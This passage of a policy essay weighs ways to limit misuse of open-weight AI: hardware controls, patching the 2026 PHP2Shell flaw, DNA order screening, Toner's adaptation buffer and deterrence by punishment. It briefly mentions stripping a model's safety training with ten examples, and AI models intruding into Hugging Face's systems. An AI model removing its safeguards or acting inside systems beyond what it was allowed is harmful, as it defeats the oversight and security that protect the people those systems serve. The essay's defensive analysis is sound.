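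His case for using hardware to control misuse is weaker. He wants hardware to address the removal of safeguards, among other threats, but he also cites an experiment that compromised a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. A limit low enough to stop such a small job would stop almost every other use of the chip. Attestation could record that the training took place, but officials would still have to find it among millions of harmless jobs.

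Falling costs make the limits harder to set. According to figures Gomes cites, hardware costs fall by about 30% a year. At that rate, the $720,000 of chips needed for K3 would cost about $250,000 after three years, which is still too much for most individuals. But the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in under two years, because smaller models became capable of the same work. A limit designed for data-centre chips might therefore have to cover gaming computers within a few years. Gomes acknowledges the trend but sees it as a reason to act sooner.

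Some dangerous models already run on hardware that no government or provider controls. CNAS (2024) noted that developers could build specialised models in areas of security concern fairly cheaply on graphics cards sold for gaming. The image generators used in CSAM cases also run on such cards. Millions of these cards are already in people's homes, and governments can't add a secure processor to them. If new cards came with restrictions, the old ones would become more valuable.

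Estimates of chip smuggling into China vary widely. CNAS cited a forecast that Chinese buyers might be able to smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year by 2025. AIAIAI.FYI reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, or about a million H100s if each used 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the larger one may cover several years and routes. But if the SemiAnalysis estimate is even roughly right, China already has a large stock of chips without the features Gomes wants.

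China can also make its own chips, or have them made. IFP, an American think tank, says that Huawei used shell companies to obtain more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon that contain a chip's circuits. One of Huawei's leading AI chips uses two dies, so the company could make up to a million of those chips from this supply. No American rule can add attestation to a Chinese design. As with the Clipper chip, foreign customers may prefer a product that the American government cannot inspect or switch off.

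These objections do not rule out hardware controls in large data centres. A few companies make the most advanced chips, and anyone training a leading model needs thousands of them in one place, so inspectors could check a manageable number of sites. Two governments could use attestation to verify a limit on training without reading each other's code. They would need a similar agreement on Chinese chips; otherwise, a developer could move its training to unmonitored hardware.

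## Defences that do not depend on who runs the model

AI models can run on gaming computers, which are too numerous for inspectors to watch as they would a few large data centres. But someone who uses such a model to plan an attack still has to break into a system or obtain materials. The system's owner can fix its security flaws, and the supplier of the materials can check buyers, without knowing whether the attacker consulted a local model, a hosted one or a textbook. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach adaptation, defined as reducing the harm from an AI capability at a given level of spread. The paper recommends adaptation alongside limits on the spread. Those limits become less feasible as more developers build advanced AI, and they also block beneficial uses.

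### The PHP repairs of October 2026

PHP is a free programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. In 2024 a developer under contract to the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language, found the first signs of a serious fault. PHP could corrupt its own memory when a request reached the memory limit at exactly the wrong moment. Nobody yet knew how to use the fault to attack a server. The security team drafted several repairs, but each risked breaking other software or creating new ways to crash a server, and choosing one required a consensus. The work stalled and restarted for months, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

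In 2026 researchers using AI found that an attacker could use the fault to run code on a server without a password.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 July | The security company Calif began auditing PHP |
| 11 August | A Calif researcher reported a way to take over servers, and OpenAI separately reported the same underlying fault |
| 17 October | Someone tried the attack on one of Amazon's decoy servers |
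| 20 October | Details of the fault and a related one leaked online |
| 21 October | The PHP project released repaired versions, and attack attempts rose into the millions |
| 26 October | A researcher had recorded 35 successful break-ins, all on decoy servers |

From August to October the foundation kept the flaws secret while programmers wrote the fixes. The largest web hosts were to get them before the public did, according to Whittaker (2026) in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*. Details began to leak on 20 October, when a user of the forum Hacker News posted some. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif also published a video of its attack by mistake, and that copies kept circulating after the company deleted it. The foundation brought the release forward by a day.

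Early on 21 October Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the repair in advance, shipped it to its own users before the official release. Attackers could then study the repaired program while everyone else waited for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks had justified the decision. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, found those reports unconvincing. Amazon recorded attempted attacks before the official release, but its researchers could not tell whether the attempts would have worked on real systems. Even if Lorenc was right about the attacks, shipping early protected Chainguard's users but put everyone else at greater risk.

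Poireault (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the release and hundreds of thousands in the two hours after it. French public offices, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna took websites offline until they could install the fix. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* that the operators of a Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices, had joined the attacks by 23 October.

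The attempts did far less damage than many people had feared. As of 26 October, nobody had publicly reported a successful attack on a real organisation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its statement that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency. The 35 break-ins were real, but they hit decoys that the researcher had made easy to attack. On 28 October, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that China-linked hackers had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls. If that report is right, the attacks did some real harm within a week.

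Whittaker attributes the small amount of damage partly to the secrecy and partly to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The small amount of damage is weak evidence that it had. Trail of Bits, another security company, had built an attack and kept it private. Its chief executive said the attack worked on ordinary servers under load. A criminal group with the same attack could have done great harm to servers whose owners had ignored the warnings.

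### The defenders' margin

These reports do not establish whether the attackers used AI, but a server updated before the attack resists it either way.

The defenders' margin is the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones, minus the time defenders need to find a flaw, repair it and install the repair. In July, AISI estimated the lag in cyber skills at four to seven months. Calif reported its attack on PHP 12 days after starting the audit, and the repair took another 71 days, for a total of 83. The table shows how many days defenders on that schedule would have left to install the repair before an open-weight model could find the flaw too.

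| Lag of open-weight models | If defenders start at once | If defenders start two months late |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (122 days) | 39 days | None; the repair comes 22 days late |
| 7 months (213 days) | 130 days | 69 days |

Starting at once means starting on the day defenders first get a closed model that can find the flaw. PHP's defenders may well have started later. The foundation had PHP scanned with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but the working attack came from Calif in August. If a model available in April could have found the flaw, the repair came about six months later, after a four-month lag would have run out.

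The table also overstates how much time defenders have. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed that an attacker with an open-weight model can work out a flaw from the published repair, so publishing the repair can eliminate most of the remaining days at once. Supplying the largest web hosts first helped for this reason, but a project cannot supply millions of small website owners early without the secret getting out.

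Skilled attackers may not wait for an open model. Whoever attacked Amazon's decoy on 17 October had either stolen details of the flaw or found it independently.

People can find flaws faster with AI, and those who repair them are falling behind as a result. Between 1 July and the release in October, PHP's security team published 15 flaws. It also had to check over 100 other reports that were mistaken, repeated earlier ones or described faults the team could not reproduce. In July the project that maintains Linux, the operating system on most servers, disclosed 442 flaws in three days, and Uren thinks AI tools probably found them. Each repair then has to reach the machines that need it.

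The PHP team is changing its rules so that a majority can choose a repair, a change that might have settled the 2024 argument much sooner. Finding money is harder than changing the rules. Whittaker notes that bug reports to the PHP Foundation are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same, and that large technology companies do not pay their share. Hiring more people to write and test repairs would lengthen the margin without restricting anyone's use of AI.

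### Machines that nobody updates

Many operators spent 21 October working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to check that it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). An organisation that keeps a list of its software can skip the first step.

Other machines will never get the repair. The PHP project fixed version 8.2 and later, so anyone running an older version has to upgrade, which can mean rewriting parts of a website. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000, or 15%, reported a version that no longer receives repairs. Researchers at Cisco estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might never get a patch. Two weeks after the release, Kaspersky's *PHP2Shell* (2026) estimated that nearly 30 million servers still lacked the update, and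 advised owners to install a second round of patches. The 5.1 million and 30 million totals clearly come from different ways of counting, and Kaspersky sells security software, but all the estimates indicate that a large group remains exposed.

A lag between open and closed models only postpones the danger to such a machine, because the machine stays the same while downloadable models improve every few months. The owner can replace the machine or disconnect it from the internet. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria points out that PHP also runs inside old home routers, storage devices and office equipment, and considers these a low risk as long as untrusted networks cannot reach them.

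Patching does not stop an intruder who has a valid password. In July, Uren's newsletter reported that a hacker had entered Romania's land registry with valid credentials, failed to extort money from the agency and then wiped its database and backups. Notaries could not record property sales for a week. A backup kept off the agency's network would have survived, whether or not the hacker used AI.

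After a break-in, defenders also have to find out what the intruder did, and a local model can help. In July, after OpenAI's models had carried out tens of thousands of automated actions inside Hugging Face's systems, the company used analysis programs built on GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the order of events, trace which passwords and keys the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. One of the intruding models was more capable than anything OpenAI had released, but GLM-5.2, a weaker open model, was good enough for reading the logs.

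This is the company's own account. GLM-5.2 helped only after the intrusion, whereas PHP's defenders relied partly on closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic to find flaws before criminals did. Defenders therefore benefit both from early access to closed models and from having an open model that no provider can deny them.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, controls on the spread of nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Advice from a model has no such bottleneck. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* concludes that safeguards modelled on nuclear inspections no longer suffice for AI. But a person who wants to build a dangerous virus also needs materials, which may include synthetic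 DNA.

Biologists order DNA by sending a company a sequence of letters, and the company makes the molecule and posts it to them. Some companies screen these orders.

1. It checks who the customer is, which institution they work for and whether they appear on a sanctions list.
2. Software compares the sequence with databases of genes from dangerous organisms and of toxins.
3. A biologist examines any match, because dangerous organisms share many harmless genes with ordinary ones.
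4. If the match is a real concern, the company asks what the DNA is for and checks that the customer's institution has approved the work.
5. The company fills or refuses the order and keeps a record. It may also report a suspicious customer to the authorities.

Filtering biology out of a model's training data makes good advice harder to get, but screening can stop someone who already has it. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel call for more rigorous screening because AI is lowering the barrier to expert knowledge.

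AI can also weaken screening. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that screening software often failed to flag harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. One of the four programs tested missed more than three-quarters of them. After an update, the programs caught on average 97% of the versions most likely to work. That is a large improvement, but missing 3% is still worrying because a single order could matter.

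Governments have relied mostly on persuasion to get sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders. At the start of 2026, no law in force in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom required every seller to do so.

| Place | Rule | Who it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A 2024 framework told researchers with federal money to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a revision within 90 days, and the deadline passed without one | Buyers without federal money, and the companies that sell to them |
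| European Union | In December 2025 the Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory | Everyone, until the Parliament and member governments adopt it |
| United Kingdom | Government guidance of October 2024 asks companies to screen | Any company that declines |

Many of the largest DNA synthesis companies voluntarily screen orders as members of an industry consortium. Screening requires software and trained staff, so a rival that skips it can charge less. A customer refused by one company can also try another. Laboratories can now buy desktop machines that make DNA, and then no outside company sees the order unless the machine's manufacturer builds in a check. A law covering both the companies and the machines would close much of this gap within one country, but customers could still order from abroad.

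### Toner's adaptation buffer

Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments should put most of their effort into defences like these. Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, accepts that advanced models could help terrorists attack power grids or make biological weapons, but she disagrees that governments must therefore keep such models out of public hands indefinitely.

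Her argument depends on the difference between monitoring the most capable models and monitoring every model that reaches a given level of ability. The cost of training the best model in the world keeps rising, so a government can monitor the frontier by concentrating on a few large projects. But once a model reaches a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. A model that can help a novice attack the power grid remains dangerous after it stops being the best, and within a few years it may run on a gaming computer.

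Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Over time, the controls would become more invasive and less effective.

She proposes treating the lag between the leading models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. For computer security, she suggests helping operators of critical infrastructure change their practices, building new AI abilities into defensive software and planning for recovery after a major attack. For biology, her suggestions include DNA screening, stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and vaccines that work against many viruses. She says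 she is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas as sketches.

Governments can also lengthen the buffer. Toner supports short delays before the release of new open models, so her position is compatible with staged releases and with some of the export controls that would fail as permanent barriers. She also wants better forecasts so that defenders can start earlier. Two months' notice would have turned failure into success in the first row of the table of margins. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that the institutes that test AI models and bodies like the international one that enforces the ban on chemical weapons could exchange information to pass on such warnings. The chemical weapons body already has scientists who review new technologies.

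Toner concedes that the buffer might be too short or the adaptation too difficult. Someone might also discover a technique that makes models already on people's computers much better at hacking. Defenders would then have no buffer, because the buffer comes from the lag in publishing new models, and these models would already be public.

The objection is most serious for biology. Scientists produced the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after they published the virus's genetic sequence. That was extraordinarily fast, but it still took longer than the four to seven months by which open models trail in cyber skills. A government could use a lag of a few months to buy masks or pass a screening law, but it could not prepare a vaccine for a virus that nobody has yet made, because scientists need to know which virus to target before they can start work on a specific vaccine.

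Some harms cannot be prevented by strengthening the target's defences. A teenager needs only a photograph and an image generator to make a fake nude picture of a classmate. The classmate cannot install a patch to prevent this, and the school can respond only after somebody finds the picture. The developer's decision whether to publish a model that makes such harms easy therefore matters more than it does for harms that targets can defend against.

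Toner's argument is therefore much stronger for hacking than for engineered viruses. It also does not settle what to do with a model if defenders cannot prepare for its dangers in time. She supports delaying its release, but a delay has to end, and another developer may have published a similar model by then.

### Punishing the user

Hacking, fraud and murder are crimes whatever tools the offender uses, so the threat of punishment also applies to people who run models at home. It deters them only if they expect the police to identify and arrest them, and if they care about being punished.

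Uren describes Scattered Spider, a group of mostly young hackers who often broke into companies by talking IT support staff into resetting passwords. American prosecutors attribute more than 100 intrusions and over $100 million in ransom payments to the group. In July 2026 a British court sentenced two members, aged 18 and 20, to five and a half years each for a 2024 attack on London's transport authority. Finland had arrested another alleged member, aged 19, and sent him to the United States.

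These cases show that the police can catch such offenders, but slowly. Allison Nixon, an expert on young cybercriminals whom Uren cites, says that the FBI waits until suspects turn 18 to arrest them because the United States has no federal juvenile system. She also says that teenagers with little concept of the future are hard to deter. A capable local model could make this problem worse by giving a 15-year-old skills that used to take years to acquire.

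Government hackers have less to fear from prosecution, since their own country will not hand them over. Even identifying them can be difficult. The first attempt on Amazon's decoy server came through a commercial service that hides its users' addresses, and Amazon could not say how the attacker had learned of the flaw. A terrorist who expects to die in an attack has no reason to fear prison.

Liability works better on people and companies with money, a licence or a reputation to lose. A clinic that runs an open-weight model without filters can expect a lawsuit if the model gives a patient dangerous advice, and its insurer may insist on filters beforehand. A security consultant who breaks into the computer systems of a client's competitor could lose their career as well as go to prison. Courts can also make such defendants pay for the damage, which they can rarely do with a teenager or a foreign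 intelligence officer.
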